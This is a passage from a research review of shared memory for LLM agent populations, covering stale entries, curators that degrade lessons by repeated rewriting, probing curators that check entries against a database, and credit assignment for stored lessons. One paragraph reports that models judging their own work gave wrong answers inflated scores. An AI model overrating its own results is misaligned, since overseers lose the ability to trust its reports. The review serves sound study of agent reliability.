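A second experiment ruled out both explanations. Each model answered the same 74 questions twice, each time from four statements. One set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. The question, the instructions and the amount of text stayed the same, so the content of that one statement must have caused any difference in the answers.

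Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly without the outdated statement. With it, Qwen2.5-7B got 44.6% right and Qwen3-14B got 87.8%. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

Staleness may not be the only reason, though. The benchmark's updates are invented, so the outdated version is often true in the real world. In another example, the capital of Australia changes from Canberra to Oderzo. A model that still answers "Canberra" may be relying on its training, and Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this effect from that of the outdated entry. No model learned the wholesaler's field names in training, so the old note should have less influence in that case. The experiment also ran Qwen3 without the thinking mode that lets it reason before answering.

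Murshed used real changes instead. For each of the 468 test questions, two versions of a memory system ranked the same statement first, and that statement was nearly always current. One version had deleted the older statements about the same fact, while the other kept them, and they filled some of the next four places. The models Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6 both answered 98% of the questions correctly without the older statements, but 33% and 68% respectively with them.

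But the test left out the dates, so these models couldn't tell which statement was newer. When each statement included its year, the scores rose to 98% and 96%, even with the older statements present. Most of the failure therefore came from missing information rather than poor judgement, and adding a date takes almost no effort. This is the best evidence that stale entries can be nearly harmless.

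Existing memory systems don't always show when a fact was valid. Murshed found that two releases of Mem0 returned no such information. Another system, Graphiti, marked facts as outdated when it stored their replacements, but its default search didn't use the marks. Changing the search to use them raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 89%.

### Stale notes with new dates

Dates can also mislead. In a second set of tasks, Hu and Ramachandran gave the models a current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar that put a meeting in Room B, and a stale note that put it in Room A. They then made the note more convincing in three steps, notably by making it look newer than the calendar entry.

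| Size of Qwen3 model | Followed the plain stale note | Followed the most convincing version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The largest model answered every question correctly without the note and got every question wrong when given the most convincing version of it. In a separate experiment that varied four features of the note independently, a newer date made the two larger models 52 and 56 percentage points more likely to follow the note, compared with 26 and 15 points for the smaller ones. A date one day newer was enough to have this effect. The larger models also read dates more accurately, which may explain the difference.

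Stale entries in a shared store can easily get new dates. If a curator rewrites the stale note about `cust_price` today, it may look newer than last month's note about `contract_price`. A store should therefore record the date of the evidence separately from the date of the text.

Hu and Ramachandran also compared remedies. Labelling each item with its source and date raised the two larger models' accuracy from about 40% to 90% and 95%, but the smaller models reached only 79% and 72%. Removing the stale item beforehand brought all four models to at least 95%. Removal works for any reader, but it requires knowing which item is stale.

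### Knowing about a change without acting on it

In the experiments described so far, the two versions openly disagree, but in *STALE* the change is only implied, as when a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Each of the 400 scenarios places such a pair of remarks in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens long. The model then answers three separate questions about each scenario (1,200 in total). One asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another assumes so, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the user's daily ride. The last is an ordinary request that depends on the change without mentioning it, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

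| Model | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, accepted most of the false assumptions, although it recognized most of the changes when asked directly. This matters for the wholesaler because a manager who asks for "a report based on `cust_price`" makes the same kind of false assumption.

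Some of the low scores may reflect reasonable caution. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The model is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could have been on holiday.

The results for LightMem, an existing memory system, help distinguish failures to find an update from failures to use it. For ordinary requests, LightMem's search returned the update 68% of the time, but the model still failed in 79% of those cases. For questions with a false assumption, search returned the update 78% of the time, and the model failed in 99% of those cases. Both the old and new versions usually stayed in the store because LightMem rarely revised anything. When an update arrived, the system often found the old entry, but it classified only 3% of those old entries as needing changes.

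CUPMEM, the benchmark's prototype, makes this decision when it writes to the store. It identifies what a new conversation changes, then looks for older entries on the same subject or on subjects the change could affect. After a move to another city, for example, it checks notes about commuting. A language model then decides whether to keep, retire or replace each entry, or mark it as uncertain. The agent that answers later can treat only the active entries as current.

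CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 9% to 68%. But the model's score on ordinary requests reached only 38%, so marking the old entry as outdated often didn't change the advice. CUPMEM also relies on a fixed list of categories for facts about a person, and a company's memory store would need a different list.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) suggests a reason for the poor results on ordinary requests. An answer can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas, a list of hikes near Seattle is wrong even though it never says where the user lives. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers for outdated assumptions, it caught all of them when the question contained a false assumption, but only 38% when the request was an ordinary one.

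Their own method instead starts by listing what has changed in the user's life, then checks the draft against each change. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, this raised the overall score on the same benchmark from 40% to 74%, and the score on ordinary requests from 56% to 78%. The starting score was low partly because the search found both halves of the conflict in only 58% of scenarios.

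The checks cost about $0.34 per scenario, or 11 cents per answer. In a separate test, the full method altered 80% of answers where nothing had changed, mostly by adding a question to the user. A restricted version altered 3% and scored 72% on the benchmark. The full method produced no significant gain on a harder set of 120 scenarios. The cost of checking every answer in a population grows with the number of answers, while correcting an entry in the store helps every agent that later reads it. Checking answers therefore makes most sense where a mistake would have serious consequences.

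### When memory does worse than no memory

The earlier example of an append-only memory that did worse than no memory comes from *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). An agent worked through 160 tasks while the tool required for each kind of task changed without notice. In the phase when the old choices were wrong, the agent succeeded on 21.0% of tasks with a memory that kept everything, 30.9% with no memory and 95.0% with TEPA, the paper's proposed method.

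TEPA files each memory under a key that identifies its subject and counts the later results for and against it. After enough bad results, TEPA archives the memory, but can restore it if the old choice starts working again. Most of TEPA's remaining errors came right after the change, before it had collected enough bad results to archive the outdated memory.

These figures are little evidence of how language models treat stale memories, because the agent in the test was a simple program with fixed rules. It could not judge a memory unreliable, as a model might. The test also favored TEPA, because every task reported whether it had succeeded and the keys were always correct. The wholesaler's old price field would not report success or failure. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success rate fell to 78%.

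Another test did use a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer questions about updated facts. The model scored 58% with a memory that kept everything and 89% with TEPA. A much simpler rule that always replaced the old value with the latest did equally well. In small tests of harder tasks, TEPA gave no advantage. It scored 4% on questions that combined several facts, against 8% for keeping everything, and 0% on a very long history, against 35%.

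TEPA shows that removing stale entries can help a great deal when the conflicting entries are known to the system. Better evidence that a language model can do worse with memory than without it comes from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose scores fell from perfect to zero because of one misleading note.

### What stronger models change

Stronger models usually do better when the prompt contains both versions and a reliable sign of which is current. In Poikarayil and colleagues' tests, the outdated statement misled Qwen3-14B much less often than Qwen2.5-7B, although those models differ in generation as well as size. On *STALE*, Qwen3.5 scored 15% with 9 billion parameters and 31% with 27 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55%, and the smaller Flash-Lite scored 22%.

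The trend has exceptions. GPT-5.4 did worse on *STALE* than Qwen3.5-27B, so general ability is a poor guide to this skill. Larger models were also easier to mislead with a false date. *Supersede* (2026) reports that neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap when agents had to keep facts up to date in a limited memory. But training a small model on the task nearly doubled its accuracy on new cases, so developers may be able to improve the skill directly.

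If that happens, stores could tolerate much more decay. When following a stale entry does twice as much harm as following a true one does good, a store breaks even with one third of its entries stale, assuming agents follow every stale entry. If they follow only 12%, which was Qwen3-14B's error rate in the four-statement test, the store breaks even with about 80% stale. However, the lower rate applies only when the agent also sees the update, and better reading doesn't help if the search misses the update or nobody has recorded it.

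These tests are a weak guide to populations of frontier agents. Many of the models were small, and even Claude Sonnet 5 already has a successor. Most of the tasks were questions about one user or one public fact, and the model had to answer from the text it was given. A working agent can often check the database directly, so it has another chance to notice that a note is wrong.

Copies of one model make the same mistakes when they read entries, just as they do when they curate them. Qwen3-14B ran without random variation, so a thousand copies given the same prompts would get the same nine of the 74 questions wrong.

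## Whether AI curators can rewrite memory without damaging it

A better reader can sometimes disregard a stale entry, but it can't recover a condition that a curator has cut from a lesson. The wholesaler's curators will keep rewriting the same lessons as new records arrive. If each rewrite damages them slightly, the store will decay even if the database never changes and every raw record is correct.

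In the most detailed experiments on this question, Zhang and colleagues found that current models damage lessons by rewriting them, often enough to cancel the benefit of having a memory. Later work with a newer model supports this finding, but also suggests ways to update a memory store that avoid much of the harm.

### Correct solutions, worse memories

Many of the experiments use puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change to new grids. Zhang and colleagues built their puzzles from six rules for choosing objects in a grid, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", and seven rules for changing them, such as recoloring or shifting, so they knew which rules each lesson should describe.

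The curator builds memories in three ways. In the one-pass condition, it reads all the records at once and writes its lessons. In the grouped condition, it does this separately for each type of task and puts the results side by side. In the streaming condition, the records arrive in batches, and the curator revises its existing lessons after each one. A working population has to use something like streaming because it never has all its records in advance.

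A bad memory could come from bad records, for example if an agent mistook a lucky guess for a good method. To rule this out, the main puzzle experiments gave the curator the correct solution to every puzzle. All three conditions also used the same records, so any difference in scores had to come from how the curator processed them.

In one test, GPT-5.4 reviewed 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory, along with their solutions, one at a time, and updated its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%). With lessons written in one pass, it still solved all or nearly all of them. The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54%, but nine failures out of 19 is 47%.

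This test probably exaggerates the damage, because choosing puzzles for a perfect score makes some drop likely on any second attempt. When Zhang and colleagues repeated it ten times, the model again scored 56% with the streamed lessons, but only 70% with the one-pass lessons. A larger set of 33 puzzles, each of which the model had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs, is more informative. The model's average score on these was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streaming and 38.5% after ten. After the tenth round, it failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten runs. If the model had a 50% chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so chance can't explain these failures.

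Streaming also scored 17 to 38 points below one-pass consolidation on ALFWorld's household tasks. Grouping the records by task type worked better than a single mixed pass. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Agent Workflow Memory turned records of past purchases into step-by-step workflows. Its success rate fell from 0.64 with 8 examples to 0.20 with 128, the same rate as with no memory.

The length of the memory doesn't seem to be the cause. Adding as many as 790,000 tokens of other puzzles to the prompt lowered scores by less than four points. An automatic search for better instructions raised the score with one damaged memory from 48% to 66%, but the instructions it found told the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with its own reasoning.

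### Stronger and weaker curators

Zhang and colleagues also let four large models manage their own memories while working through 400 puzzles. The models ran at maximum reasoning effort and could inspect, revise or delete any of their memories.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
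| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four got worse after their peak, but Sonnet 5 still ended eight points above its no-memory baseline. The test had only 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's fall from its peak amounts to six puzzles. Luck also tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores, which makes the later decline look larger.

A comparison of seven published memory systems gives some evidence that better models do less damage. With the small GPT-5.4-mini, the systems' scores fell from their peaks by an average of 20 points on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and 13 points on WebShop. With Sonnet 5, they fell by 11 and 3 points. Random variation would produce some loss by this measure even in a stable memory, since a final score can never exceed the peak. Sonnet 5's memories may therefore have hardly decayed on WebShop.

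A weak curator can ruin a good memory store. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 household tasks using ten lessons that GPT-5.4 had written. The much smaller GPT-5-nano then took over updating the lessons. After 200 updates, Qwen3.5-27B completed 22 tasks, only three more than without memory. In a similar run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one in a single step, and the number of completed tasks fell from 37 to 24. A company might still give curation to a small model because the work looks routine.

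### How lessons go wrong

One of the three mechanisms Zhang and colleagues identify is that curators merge records that don't belong together. In a run with 19 puzzles of all six types, ten rounds of updates left a single entry, which suited only puzzles with a frame. Its recipe was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The model then faced a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one color. Without memory, it wrote an eight-line program that got all ten test grids right, but with the entry it looked for a frame, followed the recipe and got all ten wrong.

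The model could tell the puzzle types apart given enough time. When it was free to choose which raw records to keep, it took 71 steps of eight puzzles each to collect examples of all six types. A curator that has to write a lesson after every batch must decide which puzzles belong together long before that.

Curators also drop the conditions under which a lesson holds. In some household tasks, the agent must examine an object under a desk lamp. After 20 updates, one memory had 42 varied entries, including separate advice on lamps, cooling and carrying two objects. After 200 updates, 21 of its 38 entries contained the advice to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved the lamp. The repeated advice had also displaced useful entries, such as one explaining that the agent can cool an object without first putting it in the fridge.

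A lesson can also keep votes it received before its meaning changed. ExpeL, another memory system, counts votes for each lesson. Its top lesson began as a concrete tip about examining one object with another and ended as advice to prioritize actions that advance the current subgoal, which an agent would do anyway. By then it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier versions. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) instead counts how many times agents have independently arrived at a lesson and preserves the count when entries merge. This count is better evidence than a model's vote, provided the merged lesson still means the same thing.

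The third mechanism is overfitting, where a curator works from a narrow range of tasks and writes lessons that fit little else. After repeated updates on puzzles of one type, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, an entry in one of the household memories was an instruction to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although other tasks of the same type end at a shelf or a countertop. A curator that read only the wholesaler's December records might likewise record that every customer wants express delivery.

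Seeing failed attempts can lead a curator to add lessons that were never true. In one run, the curator saw failed attempts as well as successes, which should have helped it discard bad lessons. But two of its five final entries described a rule that no puzzle used, apparently because it had mistaken a recurring bug in the failed programs for a deliberate method.

### Updating without rewriting

To find out which part of the update caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the curator could see and do. GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles one at a time, and with its normal streaming updates the score was 43.2%. Forbidding the curator to edit existing entries raised the score by 6.8 points. Also hiding the earlier store while the curator wrote new lessons brought the total gain to 26.8 points.

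The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step, but these numbers don't clearly support that. Repeated runs of the normal method varied by about 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier store added another 20 points. The curator's old lessons seem to have biased its new ones, so early mistakes affected all the later ones.

Hiding the store from the curator isn't practical, though. With batches of eight puzzles it didn't help, and a curator that couldn't see its duplicates wrote almost five times as many entries, which eventually overflowed the model's context. Waiting for more evidence is easier. When the curator updated its lessons after every 32 puzzles, the final score was 59%. A large population could do this with little delay because it collects hundreds of records a day.

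*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of updating memory with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the system compares the attempts to work out which decisions mattered. A curator then compares the resulting lesson with similar entries in memory. It can add entries and delete old ones, but it cannot reword the rest. In a variant, the curator could also edit and merge entries freely. The results on WebArena's simulated websites follow the same order as those on the puzzles.

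| What the curator may do | Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5.4, puzzles | Song and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, websites |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39% | 64% |
| Rewrite freely | 43% | 55% |
| Only add | 50% | 70% |
| Add and delete, without editing | 64% | 73% |
| Keep raw records instead | 77% | Not tested |

The newer model was still bad at free rewriting, scoring nine points below its no-memory baseline, but it did well under the stricter rule. Over 400 programming tasks, two established systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, improved the agent's performance at first, but it later fell below the no-memory baseline. With Hippo, the agent finished at 86% on tasks it had seen before and 82% on new ones, more than 20 points ahead of its results with either system. Hippo kept 83 entries, compared with 270 and 665 for the other two.

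This is the best evidence so far that a curator can maintain lessons over a long run. It took eight attempts at every learning task, which a population with many copies could manage more easily than a single agent. Replacing an old entry with a new one is also a kind of rewriting, but the curator has to choose which lesson to replace, and the others can't gradually change in the meantime. *Use and Disuse* tries to get a similar effect through its prompt, which lets the account of past events become less detailed with each consolidation but tells the model not to shorten established knowledge.

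Deleting one bad entry can greatly improve an agent's performance, though someone has to find the entry first. In a WebShop memory with eight workflows, one was an instruction to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable". Removing it raised GPT-5.4-mini's fully correct purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 and cut page turns from 421 to 181. This result complicates the account in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey that attributes the harm to the amount written rather than to any single bad entry.

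Measurements of a memory store's contents give little warning that it is deteriorating. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay, 2026) reanalyzed 805 memory snapshots that Zhang and colleagues had released. It tested 14 measures, such as how similar the entries were to one another, and none reliably changed before the agents' scores fell. At most 18 series of snapshots were usable for any one measure, so the analysis could have missed a weak signal. For now, the safest way to detect deterioration is to keep testing the agents with and without the store.

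### Raw records and imitation

Keeping raw records seems an easy way to avoid the damage caused by rewriting. With the correct solutions in its context, GPT-5.4 solved 77% of new puzzles, compared with 39% without memory, and its score with the solutions did not decline as more puzzles arrived. When the agents could choose between keeping records and writing lessons, they mostly kept records. With the records removed and only the lessons left, their scores fell back to the no-memory level.

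On household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 52% without memory, 91% with records that summarized individual sessions, and between 57% and 75% with three systems that distilled lessons. This suggests that merging and repeated rewriting are the main problem, since summarizing each session once did little harm. On AppWorld, lessons did best for two of the four models tested, although one of the lesson-distilling systems had access to correct answers.

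Karpathy's wiki also keeps its sources unchanged, but its user chooses good sources. Most of the records in Zhang and colleagues' tests were likewise successful or correct. Agents in ordinary use, however, produce many records of bad work.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that an agent tends to copy what it retrieves. The more a new task resembles an old one, the more the agent's answer resembles the old answer, including any mistakes. If the agent then stores its answer, a copied mistake becomes an example for later tasks, so errors can spread even when no curator rewrites the memory.

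Xiong and colleagues tested three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each started with 100 to 180 examples and then followed a different rule for adding its own work.

| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
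| Everything | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

Storing everything helped none of the three agents and made two clearly worse. The strict rule helped all three, but it used the correct answers as a stand-in for careful human review. The language model was a much less reliable judge.

The quality of the judge mattered for deletion too. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. With the strict judge, this raised the network agent's score from 63% to 68%. With the language model as judge, it lowered the score from 61% to 53%, partly because the model sometimes deleted good examples. GPT-4o-mini is old by now, and a current model would judge better. Still, even a population that avoids rewriting has to decide which records to keep.

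### What happens as the records pile up

Raw records also take up space in an agent's context. Gupta and colleagues ran agents through 5,000 crafting tasks and put the whole memory store into every prompt. The store outgrew GPT-5.4-mini's input limit of 272,000 tokens between tasks 2,000 and 2,250, and success dropped to zero and stayed there. Stores with a size limit, including one that a model kept rewriting, did not cause this collapse. The experiment used only one order of tasks, so it could have missed a gradual decline. The agent with the growing store had also solved only 4 to 8% of its test tasks before reaching the limit, so the drop to zero was small.

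One of the stable stores kept only the 40 most recent records, which limits collective learning because the population can never draw on more than those 40. A company can avoid this limit by keeping everything and letting agents search it, as disk space for text is cheap. But the search then has to find the right records among a growing number of others. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) describes a conversational agent that held 675 entries and retrieved five at a time. Its accuracy fell from about 70% to about 58% as conversations passed 100 turns. Agents also retried approaches that had already failed, in about 6% of attempts.

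A population will still need general lessons, since an agent can't learn from five retrieved sessions that, for instance, customers pay sooner after a reminder. But keeping the records makes those lessons much safer to write, because a curator can discard a bad lesson and write a new one from the original evidence. This takes more reading as the records accumulate, but curators can work on one type of task at a time, which also produced better lessons. Damage from rewriting therefore seems to create ongoing repair work rather than a lasting limit on collective learning, at least for a population that keeps its evidence and can tell which lessons need review.

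Lee and colleagues built a system along these lines, called WikiTrace. A model writes up to three short lessons from each record and never edits them. Every lesson links to the unchanged record and to an explanation of why the attempt succeeded or failed. An agent starts with the lessons and opens the record when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another or comes from a failed attempt. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with access to the records as well.

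The links also reduced the harm from bad lessons. The agent failed 6.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory when it had only the lessons, and 4.5% when it could also open the records. In the simulated text worlds, it opened records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, so it didn't have to reread everything. However, Lee and colleagues built each memory once and then froze it. They also gave the agent every lesson at the start, and a growing population would eventually have too many lessons to do that.

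Testing lessons before storing them could keep out many bad ones. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that broad lessons without clear conditions did the most harm, and that narrowing their scope made many of them safe. The paper's system tries out each new lesson on tasks where it should help, on similar-looking tasks where it shouldn't apply, and on tasks the agent can already solve. It then stores the lesson, rejects it, or narrows it and tests it again. Only 3.6% of the lessons it stored were harmful.

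Tang and colleagues could do this because their test environments reported whether each result was right. A test run when a lesson is written also can't catch a lesson that becomes false later, as the wholesaler's price note did.

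## Whether curators can check entries against the world

A curator can rewrite entries without damaging them and still keep a store full of false ones. Suppose engineers at one wholesaler moved the agreed prices last night, engineers at another left them alone, and the two companies' memory stores and session records are identical this morning. A curator that reads only the stores and records will make the same decision about the `cust_price` note at both companies, and it will be wrong at one of them. A better model wouldn't fix this, because the evidence it needs is in the database.

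Provenance doesn't solve this because, as Nakayashiki points out, an entry's link to its source stays correct even after a newer record replaces that source.

Past records are also incomplete for reasons unrelated to time. An agent may have reached the right answer by a roundabout route, or seen a rule hold for one group of products without checking the others. The curator then has to guess how broadly the lesson applies.

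### Propose, probe, commit

*Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at Microsoft, in which the agent that does a task can read the memory store but can't write to it. After the agent submits its answer, a curator receives the session record, a summary of it, the related entries and the task's grade. An ordinary curator updates the store from this material alone. A probing curator uses the same model and nearly the same instructions, but can also look things up with read-only versions of the task's tools.

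The curator proposes an entry, probes it by running queries aimed at a particular doubt, and commits. Committing can mean creating, correcting, narrowing or deleting an entry, or writing nothing. The curator can't change the database, and its queries don't count against the working agent's limit. If a company has no safe way to give the curator read access, the curator uses only the records.

One example comes from a database of product reviews. An ordinary curator had stored a rule for questions about musical instrument brands: use the table `attrs_g3`, keep the rows labelled "Brand", ignore blanks and count each product once. After a change to the database, that table name no longer existed and the current data was in `product_attributes_g3`. The rule stayed in the store, so the next agent to follow it would get an error and have to search for the new table itself.

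A probing curator can do that search first. It queries `attrs_g3`, gets the error, lists the tables, finds `product_attributes_g3` and confirms that this table has rows labelled "Brand". It then commits a rule with the new name. The store from the probing runs contained such a rule.

This is an easy case because the old name stopped working, whereas `cust_price` still returns a price. To catch the wholesaler's change, the curator would have to list the columns, notice `contract_price` and compare both fields with recent invoices. Suresh and colleagues instruct their curator to look for counterexamples and outdated mappings, so it might do this.

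### A database that changes halfway

The database questions come from CLBench, a benchmark designed to measure whether AI systems improve with experience (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Learning Bench*). It covers six kinds of work, including fixing software, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each system does the tasks twice, once keeping its experience from earlier tasks and once starting fresh on each task. Its gain is the difference between the two scores, divided by the difference between the maximum score and the fresh-start score.

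The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context and no memory system, gained only 25%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 9% and cost the most to run. But with GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gained as much as the full history did, so the result doesn't count against every memory system.

Asawa and colleagues saw agents hold on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. Memory systems added stale beliefs and false generalizations. Agents also changed their beliefs too readily. After one round of feedback on its sales forecasts, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales for five years. A round later, it predicted growth of about 16% a year for the same product. If a curator replaced an entry after every surprising result, the entries in the store would swing in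 the same way.

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions without being told how the tables are organized, and it can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. After question 20, the database changes without notice. One of the changes is almost the same as the wholesaler's. A new column, `prc_v2`, holds updated prices for electronics, while the old price column stays in place.

Suresh and colleagues ran this task five times under each condition, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and curator. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct ones scored up to one point, minus the share of the 15 queries the agent had used. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

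| What the agent had | Correct answers | Total reward, out of 40 | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 39% (±4) | 8.60 (±0.83) | 8.8 |
| Its full history in the context | 61% (±11) | 21.39 (±3.83) | 3.0 |
| A store with ordinary curation | 70% (±16) | 20.00 (±6.52) | 5.6 |
| A store with probing | 73% (±5) | 22.60 (±2.07) | 4.7 |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 39% with no memory to 73% with probing. But ordinary curation alone reached 70%, so probing added only about one correct answer in 40. The confidence interval for probing lies entirely within that for ordinary curation, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

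Results varied much less from run to run with probing, which a company might value more than a slightly higher average. But five runs is a small sample for judging variation, and in another test, results with Claude Opus 4.7 varied somewhat more with probing than without it.

Probing outscored ordinary curation even before the database changed, earning 0.541 points per question against 0.486. The published averages imply about 0.589 and 0.514 after the change. Roughly two fifths of probing's lead therefore came from the first 20 questions, when nothing had gone stale. Probing also led in a 30-question version with no change to the database, by 0.075 points per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.025 with Opus 4.7.

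Much of the benefit thus seems to come from more complete entries. In one example, the task was to count the office products that had reviews but no listed attributes. The agent without memory gave a wrong answer after seven queries. With ordinary curation, the agent had useful warnings but still needed nine queries to get the right answer. With probing, it needed only two, because an entry identified the column that linked the tables.

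### The consulting tasks

Suresh and colleagues also used 90 management-consulting tasks adapted from the APEX benchmark. The tasks fall into six groups, each with its own collection of reports, spreadsheets and slides, and agents can learn where to find things in each collection. The scoring was similar, with a limit of 100 tool calls per task.

The average rewards, summed over the six groups, were 15.4 points out of 90 without memory, 30.6 with ordinary curation, 31.8 with the full history and 34.0 with probing. Every kind of memory beat no memory in every group. Probing beat ordinary curation in five groups and scored slightly lower in the sixth, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all six.

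Probing beat ordinary curation in eight of nine comparisons across both benchmarks. If each comparison were a coin toss, probing would do this well only about 2% of the time, so the benefit is probably real, though small. The consulting tests provide little evidence about decay, because Suresh and colleagues describe no changes to the documents during the tests.

Probing may not have saved money either. In the 40-question database test, the working agent's cost fell from $1.99 to $1.68 per run, but these figures leave out the curator's cost. The agent saved less than a cent per question, so the extra probes would have to cost less than that per question to save money overall. Probes would recoup their cost much more easily in a large population, where thousands of agents might read an entry corrected by one probe.

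### When nobody grades the work

Every task in these tests was graded, and in the database task the feedback on a wrong answer included the correct answer. In one entry, an ordinary curator warned that averaging a certain price column gives 52.96 when the correct result is 96.23. The ordinary curator therefore also regularly received information about the world, which may be why probing added so little.

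The wholesaler's agents get no such feedback. A customer may complain about a wrong invoice, but nobody marks a sales report and supplies the correct total. Probing might help more here, because the curator would have no other way to find mistakes, or it might help less, because a bad grade is a hint about what to probe. A test without grades would show which effect is larger.

One CLBench task withholds the scores from agents. They estimate survival rates for a fictional disease from 20 sets of patient data, and they learned almost nothing from one set to the next. The missing scores may not be the cause, because the data also contain misleading correlations, and agents learned little at poker even though they saw how each hand ended.

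Without grades, developers often let a model judge its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini et al., 2026) found that models gave their wrong answers inflated scores, and that the most overrated answers had the most influence on later work. Stronger models and models from other developers were more accurate judges, but they still tended to misjudge the same entries. Running a program or looking up evidence can avoid this shared bias, because the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion of the answer.

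On BIRD, a set of questions that agents answer by writing database queries, accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with a memory that the agent graded itself, and 56.9% when a separate signal corrected the inflated scores. Self-graded memory therefore produced less than half the gain of memory with corrected scores.

### Judging entries by their results

A curator that can't check a claim directly can still record how well agents do when they use it. *CoMem* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this principle to build a shared store. Each agent in a team first writes its lessons to a private store. The system moves a lesson to the shared store once the agent has used it in at least three tasks and the average score on those tasks is at least the running average for all tasks.

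After each use of a shared lesson, the system updates the lesson's score, which can reach 100. Half of the new evidence comes from the task's result and half from a language model's assessment of the lesson. The system removes lessons whose scores stay below 30.

Yu and colleagues tested CoMem with four ways of organizing a team of agents. On average, it raised success by 8.0 percentage points on ALFWorld's household tasks and by 4.7 on a set of planning puzzles. Six other memory systems did worse than no memory in 19 of 24 comparisons on the puzzles. This is good evidence that careless sharing does harm. The size of CoMem's gain is less certain, because its puzzle results used the best of six settings for how soon to delete unused lessons. With one type of team, two of the other settings did worse than no memory.

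The entry test is also easy to pass by luck. If agents succeed at 80% of their tasks anyway, a lesson that has no effect will still have three successes in its first three uses about half the time. Removal can fail too, because a lesson's score depends partly on a model's opinion of it. If the world changes so that every task using a lesson fails, but the model still rates the lesson at 80 out of 100, its score will settle at about 40, which is above the removal threshold.

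The wholesaler's larger problem is that a sales report with last year's prices looks like a success, so CoMem would probably promote the stale `cust_price` note.

Curators can credit the wrong entry even when the results are accurate. Suppose agents always retrieve a note about greeting customers by name together with the note about `contract_price`. Both notes will build up the same record of success, though only one helps. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) calls the unhelpful entries hitchhikers. Entries can also get blamed for failures they didn't cause, if agents use them mainly on hard tasks.

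Simsek measured the effect in a simulation where each memory's true usefulness was known. When agents picked memories at random, the ranking by success records had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking after 10,000 tasks. When some memories came up mainly on hard tasks, the correlation fell to about −0.33, so the better memories tended to rank lower. Counting only the hard tasks raised it to just 0.14.

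An old entry may also get no credit for helping an agent write a better one. *MemQ* (2026) describes a method that passes some of the credit back along the provenance links, and the method improved results on eight benchmarks. But an entry that didn't help could still get credit this way.

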